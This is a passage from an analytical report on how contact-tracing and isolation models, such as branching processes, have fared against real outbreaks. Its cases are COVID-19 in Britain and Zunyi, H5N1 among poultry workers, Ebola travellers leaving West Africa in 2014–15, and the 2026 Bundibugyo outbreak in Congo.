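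Hellewell, Funk and Eggo replied that real delays were closer to their short one, at 4.6 days from symptoms to isolation in Shenzhen and 3 days for local cases in Singapore by the end of February. They also accepted that their 15% baseline for presymptomatic transmission was too low, and cited a new estimate of about 45%. The new estimate weakens the rerun more than the argument about delays does. At 45%, even isolation at the first symptom leaves an Rc of about 1.1, so isolation with the one-day delay would not contain an outbreak in this model, even with perfect tracing, unless contacts went into quarantine before they fell ill.

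The two sides also disagreed about capacity. Hellewell, Funk and Eggo warned against treating the chance of control as a measure of feasibility, and cited an estimate that the United States would need 100,000 more tracers. In *The uncertainties in modelling the COVID-19 pandemic*, Gurdasani and Ziauddeen replied that a model should first identify the best strategy, and governments could then build the capacity for it, as many had done. That is reasonable advice for a government with months to prepare, but it would have been less useful to Britain in the second week of March, when cases were growing faster than anybody could train tracers.

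### Which way the assumptions push

| Assumption in the model | What it leaves out | Likely error in the chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation stops all transmission | Infections within homes and hospitals | Too high |
| Tracers can handle any number of cases | Slower, poorer tracing as cases mount | Too high |
| Everybody with symptoms eventually isolates | People who never come forward or who break the rules | Too high |
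| No more than 10% of infections are silent | Higher estimates from later studies | Too high |
| Contacts stay at large until they fall ill | Quarantine, and testing of people without symptoms | Too low |
| No other measures are in force | Masks, distancing and closures | Too low |

More of these errors are optimistic than pessimistic, but their size matters more than their number. The largest pessimistic omission is quarantine, because tracing can't prevent presymptomatic transmission without it. The team left it out because few countries were quarantining all contacts at the time, although some were already quarantining travellers.

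The early COVID-19 model's assumption of unlimited capacity is harder to defend, particularly for the larger outbreaks. Yuan and Blakemore (2021), in *The impact of multiple non-pharmaceutical interventions on controlling COVID-19 outbreak without lockdown*, studied Hong Kong's third wave, in which delays in testing and tracing grew with the outbreak. The early model instead assumes that tracing stays equally fast as cases increase.

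The model's code descends from an earlier simulation of Ebola vaccination. The team has shared it since 2020 as a package for the statistical language R, and released version 1.0.0 of the package, *ringbp* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. Users can now change several of the model's assumptions, for example by switching on quarantine or letting isolated people infect others. The sample run on the package's page, epiforecasts' *{ringbp}*, starts with one case, an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.16, and lets each isolated person infect 0.5 others on average. Six of its ten simulated outbreaks die out, compared with the 79% expected with no control at all. The shortfall can only be due to chance in such a small sample, which is a good reason to run a simulation 1,000 times.

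### Later evidence and later models

Estimates of silent infection rose, as those of presymptomatic transmission had. *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool* cites estimates that 31% to 42.5% of infections were silent, at least three times the highest value Hellewell and colleagues tried, and that 44% of transmission from people who developed symptoms happened before the symptoms began. Suppose R0 is 2.5, 31% of infections are silent, and silent carriers are as infectious as everyone else, as the 2020 model assumes. Isolating all other cases at the first symptom would then leave an Rc of about 1.5. Silent carriers were probably less infectious than other cases, but the optimistic reading of the 2020 results clearly depended on values that turned out too low.

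Later models therefore gave more weight to quarantine and to measures that reduce everybody's contacts. *Effectiveness of isolation, testing, contact tracing, and physical distancing* (Kucharski, Klepac and colleagues, 2020) used records of the social contacts of more than 40,000 people in the United Kingdom. In its model, isolating people with symptoms at home cut transmission by 29%. Adding household quarantine and manual tracing of all contacts raised the cut to 64%, close to the best case in James and colleagues' model. Control at an R0 of 2.5 requires a 60% cut, so this combination would be just enough. But with 1,000 new symptomatic cases a day, most of the tracing strategies would send another 15,000 to 41,000 people into quarantine every day.

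Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, examined the timing of each step. In their model, shortening the wait for a test reduced transmission most, and the best combination of fast testing and wide, fast tracing could prevent up to 80% of transmission. According to a Johns Hopkins review of the study, they assumed that physical distancing had already brought R down to 1.2, so tracing had to reduce transmission much less than in Hellewell and colleagues' model. Even so, as a University of Washington summary notes, tracing every contact could not bring R below 1 if testing and tracing took three days or longer. App-based tracing coped better with delays than conventional tracing, but only because the model assumed that the app would reach a large share of contacts, which, as Ferretti and colleagues' calculation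 implies, requires most people to use it.

The systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* covers 18 modelling studies and reaches a similar target: health workers should isolate a case and quarantine at least 80% of its contacts within two to three days of the case's first symptoms. The review rates the modelling evidence as high-certainty, but only assuming prompt, thorough tracing and effective quarantine, and rates the evidence from 14 observational studies as very low-certainty. The modelling is therefore better evidence of what good tracing would achieve than of what any government achieved.

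### Places that contained the virus and one that did not

Taiwan stopped local transmission after its first imported cases in early 2020. *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation* (Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to tracing and isolation together with other measures, including masks. Hong Kong did not eliminate the virus, but recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months of the pandemic.

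These successes show that early containment was possible, which the most pessimistic scenarios would not have suggested. But they are poor tests of whether tracing and isolation were enough, because neither place relied on those measures alone. The same problem affects Gurdasani and Ziauddeen's comparison of South Korea with Italy. Both countries recorded their tenth death at about the same time, but by 12 March 2020 South Korea had 66 deaths and Italy 827. South Korea tested and traced on a large scale, but as Hellewell, Funk and Eggo pointed out, it also closed schools and universities and enforced quarantine with phone apps that tracked people's locations.

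The United Kingdom confirmed its first cases by 31 January 2020 and had almost 4,000 by 20 March, about a hundred times the largest starting number in the model. By then it had stopped tracing contacts in the community and was closing schools and social venues. Because tracing had stopped, the country's early failure to contain the virus is little evidence of what sustained tracing would have done. At most, it confirms that an outbreak soon outgrows the conditions in the model.

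NHS Test and Trace, the national tracing programme that followed, is a better test of tracing in practice. The government estimated that tracing lowered R in October 2020 by 2% to 5%. In February 2021, the head of the programme said that around 20,000 people a day were ignoring instructions to isolate. That figure was based on 80% of people complying, a higher share than surveys suggested.

*Contact tracing is an imperfect tool* extends the 2020 model to explain these results. In its worst scenario, based on a British survey, about 12% of people with symptoms report them, 18% isolate when they fall ill and 11% isolate when tracers call. Faster or wider tracing then makes no visible difference. In a better scenario, the three figures are 50%, 70% and 65%, and tracing 80% of contacts lowers R by 6% to 13%, depending partly on adherence and speed. The 2020 model in effect set all three figures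 at 100% for people with symptoms, so it could not have predicted this failure.

The extended model also shows how little time tracers have to contain an outbreak. In one example, people report symptoms and isolate reasonably often, distancing is in force, and tracers find 80% of contacts. If testing and tracing take two days, the chance of an outbreak of more than 2,000 cases stays below 50% only until there have been 166 infections, including undetected ones. If both are instantaneous, the limit rises to 357. An epidemic that doubled every three days, as Britain's first wave roughly did, would reach the higher limit only about three days after the lower one.

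### Twelve cases in Zunyi

An outbreak in the Chinese city of Zunyi in October 2021 came much closer to the conditions of the 2020 model. *Effects of contact tracing and nucleic acid testing on the COVID-19 outbreak* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) traced it to a traveller who was probably infected in Lanzhou on 11 or 12 October and returned to Zunyi on 17 October. The traveller played mahjong in a room with about two dozen other people, most of them in their seventies. On 18 October, the traveller tested positive in routine screening of people arriving from high-risk areas. Health workers quickly traced and quarantined the traveller's contacts. The outbreak ended with 12 cases, all recorded by 25 October, in a city of 6.6 million people.

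Feng and colleagues adapted the 2020 model by adding vaccination, mass testing and immediate isolation of traced contacts. They assumed an R0 of 5, a tracing probability of 90% and eight infections caused by the traveller. They took the vaccine to be 59% effective, and 76% of the city had received it, so about 45% of people were protected. In 20,000 runs, the outbreak exceeded 20 cases 8.8% of the time and 100 cases 0.1% of the time, so an outbreak of 12 did not require much luck under the model's assumptions.

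The speed of the response probably mattered most. Under these assumptions, the eight people would have infected about 22 others if nobody had intervened, or 2.75 each. Investigators attributed only one or two infections to them, because most had caught the virus within about a day of the traveller's positive test and went into quarantine before they could have been very infectious. The response began one day after the traveller returned, and few health departments could match that without routinely testing arrivals.

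Feng and colleagues concluded that vaccination and tracing had done more than mass testing. The dates support the conclusion about testing, since mass testing began in the city's central districts on 23 October, five days after the traveller's test. The evidence that vaccination did more is weaker. Their estimate from the outbreak put the vaccine's effectiveness at 16.7%, not 59%, with an uncertainty range from 3% to nearly 100%, so the data barely constrain it. If 16.7% were correct, vaccination would have protected only about 13% of people, and tracing would deserve more of the credit. One outbreak can't settle the matter, and the model's parameters were chosen with this outbreak in mind.

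### A similar model for bird flu

Researchers have since used the same approach for H5N1, a bird flu virus that has occasionally passed between people but has never kept spreading among them. In *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations*, Avkan, Gokool and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom who work or live with birds, mostly poultry farmers, how many people they had met in the past day. The average was 4.6. The researchers put the 197 usable answers into a branching process that starts with one person infected by a bird, and ran it 9,000 times for each setting, with R0 values up to 1.1.

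They assumed that 40% of infections are silent and that tracers find 40% of the contacts of people with symptoms. Traced contacts isolate on the day they fall ill, and nobody else isolates. With an R0 of 1.1, these measures cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to 7. The benefit shrank as the share of silent infections rose, for the same reason as in the COVID-19 model.

The outbreak sizes may be inaccurate. Avkan and colleagues report no onward transmission when R0 was below 0.2, but with an R0 of 0.1, 9,000 first cases should infect about 900 people. The program probably calculates each person's infections as a fraction of their contacts and rounds the result to a whole number. If so, its R0 isn't quite the true average number of infections per case. This should affect the comparison between outbreaks with and without control less than it affects the sizes.

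Tracing 40% of contacts prevents four-fifths of infections here because R0 is so close to 1, whereas twice as much tracing barely reduced transmission in Britain. Under these assumptions, tracing lowers the reproduction number by only about 13%, much like good tracing in the extended COVID-19 model. With an R0 of 1.1, that brings Rc down to about 0.96, so every chain eventually ends. But the margin is small. An earlier study of H5N1 in family clusters estimated a reproduction number of 1.14, which the same cut would bring to 0.99. At 1.2, Rc would remain above 1.

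## Ebola cases carried out of West Africa, 2014 to 2015

Ebola is much easier to contain by isolation than COVID-19, because people with Ebola infect others mainly once they are ill. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* (Coltart, Lindsey and colleagues, 2017) reports that symptoms took an average of 11.4 days to appear in the West African epidemic, and that people become infectious only when they have symptoms. Fraser and colleagues' θ is therefore close to zero, and tracers who learn of a case promptly usually have a week or more to find the contacts. The virus spreads through direct contact with blood and other body fluids, so most of the people at risk are relatives and carers whom the patient can name. *Critiquing the response to the Ebola epidemic* adds that infectiousness is low in the first three days of illness and highest around death, which gives health workers more time to isolate a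 patient.

The main exceptions are funerals and hospitals. Mourners in the region often wash, touch and kiss the body when it is most infectious. *Successful Control of Ebola Virus Disease* reports that investigators linked 365 deaths to the funeral of one traditional healer in Sierra Leone. In *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa*, Agua-Agum, Ariyarajah and colleagues (2016) found that a quarter of the 9,711 exposures patients reported were at funerals. Among exposures to source patients who went into hospital, excluding funerals, an estimated 42% came after admission (uncertainty range 12% to 54%). Ebola spread less from specialised units than from ordinary hospitals, where a traveller with an undiagnosed fever usually goes.

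### The 56 patients

By late April 2015, seven people had carried Ebola out of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone while incubating it or already ill. In *Estimates of Outbreak Risk from New Introductions of Ebola*, Toth, Gundlapalli and colleagues (2015) used these introductions to estimate how large an outbreak one such traveller might cause. They counted the people infected by each of the 56 documented patients who had spent at least part of their infectious period in one of 12 other countries.

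| How the patient came to be there | Patients | People they infected | R (90% interval) | k (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelled while incubating or ill | 7 | 20 | 2.9 (0.6 to 6.1) | 0.4 (0.2 to 1.3) |
| Evacuated for treatment | 20 | 1 | 0.05 (0 to 0.1) | too few infections to tell |
| Caught Ebola in the new country | 29 | 8 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.5 (0.2 to no upper limit) |

(The paper's own summary gives 19 and 9 infections for the first and last groups, but its list of patients adds up to 20 and 8, and an R of 2.9 requires 20.)

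The virus was the same in all three groups. Evacuated patients arrived already diagnosed, at hospitals that had prepared for them. Many of the people infected locally caught the virus before anyone had recognised the disease, but most of them fell ill, and so became infectious, only after health workers had begun looking for cases. Travellers who were already ill could meet relatives, doctors and nurses while nobody suspected Ebola.

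### A model in two stages

Toth and colleagues used a branching process with two reproduction numbers, because a single R can't represent this difference. The first patient infects R0 people on average, and each later case infects an average of Rc. They set R0 at 3 and Rc at 0.3, rounding the estimates for travellers and local cases. Because Rc is below 1, every outbreak in the model ends, and only its size is uncertain.

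Let p(z) be the probability that the first patient infects z people, and let q(z, x) be the probability that the chains starting from those z people contain x cases in total, including the z. The probability of exactly x transmissions is then

P(x) = p(1)q(1, x) + p(2)q(2, x) + … + p(x)q(x, x)

The appendix to *Estimates of Outbreak Risk from New Introductions of Ebola* gives q(z, x) as z/x times the probability that x cases infect exactly x − z people in total. If the first patient infected z of the x cases, the other x − z must have caught the virus from someone among the x. The factor z/x removes the arrangements in which the chains die out before reaching all x people.

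For example, an outbreak can have exactly two transmissions in two ways. The first patient may infect two people who infect nobody, which has a probability of 8.3% when k is 1. Or the first patient may infect one person, who infects one more, and that last person infects nobody. This has a probability of 2.6%, so the total is about 11%.

Toth and colleagues then changed the two stages separately. In one variation, better care of later cases lowers Rc to 0.1. In another, health workers identify the first patient on arrival, so that this patient also infects only 0.3 people on average. The ranges in the table cover k values of 0.1, 1 and 10. (The paper's text has "more than" 10 and 100 transmissions, but its results match the equations for 10 or more.)

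| Scenario | Average transmissions | 10 or more | 100 or more | Size exceeded once in 10,000 introductions (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient 3, later cases 0.3 | 4.3 | 7% to 13% | up to 0.4% | 49 |
| First patient 3, later cases 0.1 | 3.3 | 1% to 10% | up to 0.2% | 36 |
| Everybody 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.04% to 1% | below 0.01% | 15 |
| Everybody 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% at most | below 0.01% | 5 |

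Recognising the first patient prevents more transmissions than improving the care of later ones. The first patient infects R0 people on average, and each of them starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − Rc) cases, so the average number of transmissions is R0/(1 − Rc). Lowering Rc from 0.3 to 0.1 shortens the average chain only from 1.43 cases to 1.11, because most local cases infect nobody, whereas recognising the first patient removes nine-tenths of the chains. Together, the two measures reduce transmission by more than their separate effects would suggest, because a recognised first patient also receives the better care.

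This ranking depends on Rc already being low. If later cases infected 0.9 people each instead of 0.3, the average outbreak would have 30 transmissions. Recognising the first patient, so that he or she also infected only 0.9 people, would cut that to 9, while improving the care of later cases until Rc was 0.3 would cut it to 4.3. A country with weak hospitals and few tracers should therefore probably work on lowering Rc first, even though Toth and colleagues stress the surveillance of travellers.

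The value of k matters little for the chance of a moderate outbreak but a great deal at the extremes. The appendix's equations give these results for the first scenario:

| | k = 10 | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller infects nobody | 7% | 25% | 71% |
| 10 or more transmissions | 7% | 13% | 11% |
| 100 or more transmissions | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.4% |

A health ministry that plans for the typical traveller would therefore be least prepared when transmission is most uneven. Toth and colleagues criticise an earlier estimate of how many hospital beds the United States might need, which assumed that each imported case would cause at most two further infections. In their first scenario with a k of 1, half the introductions lead to more than two.

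### Nigeria, July to October 2014

The largest of the seven outbreaks began with a Liberian official who had cared for a sibling with Ebola. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, report that he developed a fever on 17 July in a Monrovia hospital, where doctors were observing him for possible Ebola. He left against their advice and flew on 20 July to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He was very ill on arrival and went straight to a private hospital. He denied any contact with Ebola, and the doctors treated him for malaria.

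When the treatment failed, the doctors began to suspect Ebola. One person who took part in the response, interviewed for *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* (Otu, Ameh and colleagues, 2017), recalled that on 22 July a Liberian official wanted the hospital to release the patient so he could attend a meeting in another city. The lead doctor refused and had a barrier put across the patient's door. A laboratory in Lagos confirmed Ebola on 23 July, and the patient died two days later.

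The outbreak was recognised three days after the traveller who brought Ebola to Nigeria arrived. In the earlier outbreaks that Matson and colleagues studied, recognition took a median of 44 days from the suspected first case. Even so, the traveller infected 12 or 13 people, depending on the study. Fasina, Shittu and colleagues (2014) found in *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* that nine health workers caught the virus from him before anyone had identified it.

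Nigeria's government set up an emergency centre on 23 July, borrowing its structure and some of its staff from the national polio programme. The first days were chaotic, and few health workers would staff the isolation ward. But more than 150 tracers in Lagos were soon checking contacts in person every day, and by late September the teams had made about 18,500 visits to 894 contacts. Contacts who fell ill waited in an isolation ward for a test result, which usually took less than a day.

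One contact who had been isolating at home left for Port Harcourt, more than 400 kilometres from Lagos, where a doctor treated him in a hotel room. The doctor caught Ebola and died on 22 August, after infecting a spouse and a fellow patient. Musa, Adedire and colleagues (2015), in *Epidemiological profile of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria, July-September 2014*, count only four of the country's 20 cases in Port Harcourt but 530 of its 899 contacts, so this one failure of tracing more than doubled the number of contacts to follow.

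The last patient fell ill at the end of August. WHO declared the outbreak over on 20 October, after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. Eight of the 20 patients had died.

Fasina and colleagues divided the cases into generations. The traveller infected 12 people, those 12 infected five, and those five infected two, so the average number of people each case infected fell from 12 to about 0.4 and stayed there. Control can't explain the whole fall, because the traveller was severely ill and treated by staff without full protection, which made infection unusually likely. The 0.4 is better evidence of control, because each case in Liberia and Sierra Leone was infecting between 1.5 and 2 others at the time.

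Althaus, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria*, fitted a smooth curve to the same outbreak. They estimated an R0 of 9.0, with an interval from 5.2 to 15.6, and found that the reproduction number fell below 1 on day 15, 12 days after control began. The model makes transmission decline gradually from day 3 and treats patients as equally infectious throughout their illness, so day 15 shouldn't be taken as a measure of how long Nigeria had to act. The traveller was dead by day 5 and had already infected everyone he ever would. The emergency centre had to find those 12 or 13 people before they infected others, and it had about 11 days to do so, the typical gap between his symptoms and theirs.

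### What a delay or a missed case would have cost

Fasina and colleagues also simulated later responses. Each run started with the traveller and 12 people he had already infected, with an R0 of up to 2 before control. Control cut the time between symptoms and diagnosis from five days to one and made hospital patients 80% less infectious. Arizona State University's *Rapid interventions key to preventing Ebola outbreak* reports outbreaks of 15 to 106 cases if control began on day 3, 23 to 282 cases if it began on day 20, and 93 to 2,771 cases if it began on day 50.

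The real outbreak, with 20 cases, is near the bottom of the first range, so Nigeria either controlled transmission better than in the model or had some luck. The upper figures for long delays are probably too low, because control in the model works as well on day 50 as on day 3. Nigeria's tracers followed about 45 contacts per case. At that rate, 2,771 cases would mean more than 120,000 contacts, and tracing would probably have broken down long before that point.

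Althaus and colleagues put the risk of an outbreak from a single undetected case at 89%. They used the formula 1 − 1/R0, which assumes that k is 1, and an R0 of 9 that depends largely on one patient. Toth and colleagues cite a k of 0.18 from transmission chains in Guinea. With that k and the same R0, the extinction equation gives a risk of 43%. Althaus and colleagues describe the start of the outbreak as a superspreading event, and say that their R0 shouldn't be confused with the estimates of around 1.5 to 2.5 for the three worst-hit countries. With an R0 of 2 and a k of 0.18, the risk is about 18%. An undetected case in Lagos would have been very dangerous, but 89% is too high for an average traveller.

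### The other six travellers

The second-largest outbreak among the seven was in Mali. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* describes a religious leader from Guinea who went into a clinic in the capital, Bamako, on 25 October 2014 with kidney failure and died two days later. Toth and colleagues attribute five infections to him directly, and two more followed. He and the traveller in Lagos account for 18 of the 20 infections that the seven travellers caused. Doctors at first mistook both men's Ebola for another illness, which supports the emphasis on recognising the first patient.

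The other two infections were in Dallas, and they fit the argument less well. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reports that an emergency department sent a man home on 25 September 2014 with a diagnosis of possible sinusitis, five days after he arrived from Liberia. He came back by ambulance on 28 September, and the hospital isolated him and tested him for Ebola. Tracers found 48 people exposed to him without full protection, including 17 in the community, and none fell ill. The two people he infected were nurses who had worn protective equipment while caring for him. Recognising Ebola at the first visit might not have prevented their infections, because they would have nursed him with the same equipment and training.

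The R0 of 3 in the two-stage model therefore reflects both slow recognition of Ebola and a lack of preparation to treat it. Toth and colleagues acknowledge this in describing their delayed-control scenario, but their main comparison assumes that identifying the first patient solves both problems. In Dallas, the hospital would still have been unprepared to treat Ebola even if it had identified the first patient immediately.

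In Senegal, late recognition led to no further cases. *Importation and Containment of Ebola Virus Disease* (Mirkovic, Thwing and Diack, 2014) describes a young man from Guinea who fell ill in Dakar around 16 August and spent about a week as an outpatient at a neighbourhood health post. He told nobody that he had been near Ebola. Health workers in Guinea, who had learned about him from his mother and sister, raised the alarm on 27 August, the day after he went into hospital. None of his 67 known contacts caught the virus, though 34 of them lived with him. He had been ill for ten days, much longer than the traveller in Lagos, so chance must have accounted for much of the difference between the two outbreaks.

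Two travellers were health workers who had treated Ebola patients and knew what to watch for. *Ebola Virus Disease in a Humanitarian Aid Worker* (Yacisin, Balter and colleagues, 2015) describes the case in New York, where a doctor who had been taking his temperature twice a day reported a slight fever on 23 October. A trained ambulance crew took him straight to a hospital that had prepared for such a case. Nobody else fell ill, and the city's health department alone spent $4.3 million.

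*Lack of Secondary Transmission of Ebola Virus from Healthcare Worker* (Crook, Smith-Palmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a British nurse who became feverish on a flight to London in December 2014. Staff at Heathrow took her temperature several times, found it normal and let her fly on to Glasgow, where she called the health service as her symptoms worsened. Doctors diagnosed Ebola the next day, and none of her 238 contacts caught it. She was in the first days of illness, when infectiousness is low, so she might have infected nobody even if the response had been slightly slower.

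The seventh traveller, a two-year-old girl who was already ill on the journey from Guinea to Mali, also infected nobody.

These cases suggest that recognising Ebola depends more on briefed travellers, alert doctors and calls from neighbouring countries than on airport checks. Nigeria had screened more than 720,000 passengers at its ports and airports by the end of September 2014 and found no cases.

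### Few travellers, and a selected group of countries

The estimate of 2.9 for travellers depends heavily on the introduction into Nigeria. The other six travellers infected seven people, an average of 1.2. The interval of 0.6 to 6.1 reflects this, but the main results use a fixed R0 of 3, so their range of 7% to 13% covers only the uncertainty about k. If R0 were 1.2, the average outbreak would have fewer than two transmissions instead of 4.3.

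The data can rule out a k as high as 10 for travellers, but little else. With an R0 of 3 and a k of 10, a traveller would infect 13 or more people only about once in 3,300 introductions. With a k of 1 it would happen 2.4% of the time, and with a k of 0.1 about 7%, which gives a 40% chance of seeing it at least once among seven travellers. A k of 0.1 fits best, and it is also the value under which very large outbreaks are possible, but seven travellers are too few to estimate how often those would happen.

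All seven outbreaks were contained, but this does not prove that containment was nearly certain. If each introduction had only a 65% chance of being contained, all seven would still be contained about 5% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the Rc of 0.3 comes from cases in a sample of countries where, almost by definition, containment worked. Toth and colleagues left out Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone because the epidemic was there. But Liberia and Sierra Leone had also imported the virus, from Guinea, where it had spread for weeks before anyone identified it. If the outbreak in Lagos had grown into an epidemic, Nigeria would probably have been excluded too.

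The countries in the sample also had warning, since the epidemic had been known for four months when the first of the seven introductions occurred. Senegal had trained health workers in infection control and contact tracing, and New York had begun preparing in July. The estimate of 7% to 13% is reasonable for a country that expects Ebola, can test for it within a day or so and has the staff to follow hundreds of contacts. In a country without those advantages, both R0 and Rc could be higher, and if Rc were above 1 the outbreak might not end.

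## The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak: one virus, different outcomes

In 2026, Ebola spread through a part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had few of those advantages, and travellers carried the same virus to countries that had more of them. The virus was Bundibugyo, a species of Ebola virus first identified in Uganda in 2007. By 2 December 2026, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, and the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones. Uganda had declared its outbreak over in July, after 20 cases.

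### About three months unnoticed

Nobody knows when the virus first passed from an animal to a person. The model described below puts the date between late January and late February. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* lists possible warnings from March, including a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu province with unresolved laboratory results. The first case known to WHO was a health worker in Bunia, the capital of neighbouring Ituri province, who fell ill on 24 April and may well have caught the virus from a patient.

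On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, which is designed to detect another species of the virus, and all came back negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and the government declared an outbreak the same day. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. Only 24 of the 246 were in isolation, and tracers had listed 65 contacts, about one for every four suspected cases.

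WHO calls this a four-week detection gap, although the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are less than three weeks apart. The full response delay was probably much longer. If the first infection was around 19 February, the middle of one of the model's estimates, 85 days passed before the declaration, almost exactly the delay in West Africa in 2013 and 2014. Think Global Health (2026) calculates that this outbreak was five times as large as the West African one when officials announced each.

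Confirmed cases rose fast in June and July. WHO (2026) counted 1,460 in Congo by 1 July, including 838 from the previous three weeks, or about 40 a day. By 12 August, WHO (2026) had counted 4,665, or 76 a day since the start of July, though some of these were older cases that officials added in a data correction. The pace then levelled off at about 80 a day until 7 September, when the count reached 6,757, and averaged 67 a day from then until 2 December. A steady daily count suggests a reproduction number close to 1, unless laboratories had reached the limit of what they could test.

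### The projections of early June

Three weeks after the declaration, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a branching-process model of the outbreak, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026). Each run starts with one person infected by an animal and proceeds much like a run of the early COVID-19 model, except that people become infectious only once they have symptoms and can still infect others after death. The run stops when a generation infects nobody or when deaths reach 5,000.

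Mooring and colleagues had to match these runs to an outbreak of unknown size. On 24 May, Congo reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so the team made three versions of the model, assuming 50, 100 or 200 deaths by that date. They kept a run only if its first death occurred by 24 April and it had reached the assumed number of deaths by 24 May, and they continued until they had 500 such runs for each version.

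In every run they kept, isolation began on 24 May. It covered 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of people with symptoms, after an average delay of two days, and it stopped all further transmission from them. The projections ran to 22 August. The table gives the results for the version with 50 deaths. The Rc values are calculated from the model's settings and its median R0 of 2.51.

| Share of cases isolated | Approximate Rc | Runs with 20,000 or more cases by 22 August |
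|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.4 | none |

If isolation were immediate, it would have to cover more than 1 − 1/2.51 of cases, or about 60%, to control the outbreak. That threshold lies between the 50% scenario, in which the outbreak keeps growing, and the 70% scenario, in which it shrinks. With the two-day delay and the settings in *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, about 11% of a case's transmission happens before isolation. This raises the threshold to about 68%, so isolating 70% of cases is only just enough.

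Even with 70% isolation, an outbreak with an R0 above about 2.6 would grow, and a quarter of the runs had an R0 above 2.8. This probably explains why Mooring and colleagues found that, at that level of isolation, 20% of the runs with an above-median R0 reached 2,000 deaths, while none of the runs with a below-median R0 did.

Comparing the three versions also shows the effect of a delayed response. Raising the assumed deaths from 50 to 200 made the median date of the first infection three weeks earlier, 29 January instead of 19 February, so the virus had three more weeks to spread before the response. With 70% isolation in both versions, the chance of at least 10,000 cases rose from 6% to 42%. Mooring and colleagues attribute the danger mainly to the size of the outbreak when it was confirmed, and found no evidence that R0 was unusually high.

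Matching the runs to a number of deaths barely changed R0, whose median was about 2.5 before the matching and 2.51 afterwards, so the figure is an assumption drawn from earlier Ebola outbreaks. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) calls it relatively high. An estimate from the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak in Congo was 1.37, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.02. Another group's estimate for the 2026 outbreak ran from 1.29 to 3.06, which includes both 1.37 and 2.5.

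The choice of R0 makes a large difference. If R0 were 1.37, isolating about 30% of cases with the same delay would be enough. Since the outbreak was still growing in July, either R0 was higher than that or fewer than 30% of cases were being isolated promptly. Both are plausible in Ituri. On the day of the declaration, only 24 of 246 suspected cases were in isolation, a smaller share than in the model's worst scenario.

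### What the August counts can test

Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths on 22 August, the day the projections end, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists. At first sight, the case count fits the 70% scenario, in which 94% of runs had fewer than 10,000 cases.

The deaths fit that scenario less well. 90% of its runs had fewer than 2,000 deaths, but the real outbreak had already passed that number in confirmed deaths alone. In the model, about a third of patients die, as in the earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. If that rate is right, the 2,642 confirmed deaths imply about 8,000 cases, and more if some deaths went unconfirmed. Nearly half of the confirmed patients had died, possibly because the disease was deadlier this time or because many people with milder illness were never tested.

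Estimates of missed cases vary even more. The ECDC review cites a model by the Epiforecasts group, which estimated that infections in mid-June were between 3.0 and 10.2 times the 782 confirmed cases. Testing expanded after that, so the ratio had probably fallen by August. If it was still 3, there had been about 16,500 infections by 22 August. A ratio of 3.6 would bring the total to 20,000.

The counts therefore can't show which scenario came closest to what happened. A true total of 12,000 cases, for example, could have resulted from isolating half of cases, from isolating 70% in an outbreak that was larger in May than the 50-death version assumes, or from poor isolation and a low R0. People may also have protected themselves by avoiding the sick, which the model leaves out. The bleakest combination, 20% isolation with an R0 of 2.5, is less likely because it would usually have produced well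 over 20,000 cases.

### Contacts followed and contacts never listed

Reports on contact tracing in Congo seem to contradict each other. WHO's December update puts weekly follow-up at 79% to 84% over the previous eight weeks, below the 95% target but not disastrous. Yet in late September, Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, said he expected about 60 contacts per case, or 420,000 for roughly 7,000 cases, but tracers had only about 30,000 on their list (The Straits Times, *Congo Ebola contact tracing falls far short as outbreak spreads*, 2026).

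The two figures measure different steps. Follow-up is the share of listed contacts whom health workers see, so a team can reach 100% follow-up with a very short list. On 12 August, health workers saw 17,460 of the 20,740 people on the list, or 84%. Kaseya's figures concern the earlier step of listing contacts.

Tracers had probably listed more than 7% of contacts, the share given by dividing 30,000 by 420,000. Contacts leave the list after 21 days, and the earlier WHO totals of 10,821 on 1 July and 20,740 on 12 August count only people under follow-up at the time. If the 30,000 is the same kind of count, it should be compared with the contacts of the previous three weeks' cases. At about 70 cases a day and 60 contacts per case, there would have been about 1,500 cases and 90,000 contacts, so tracers would have listed about a third of those contacts. Most patients may also have fewer than 60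 contacts, as Uganda listed about 42 per case.

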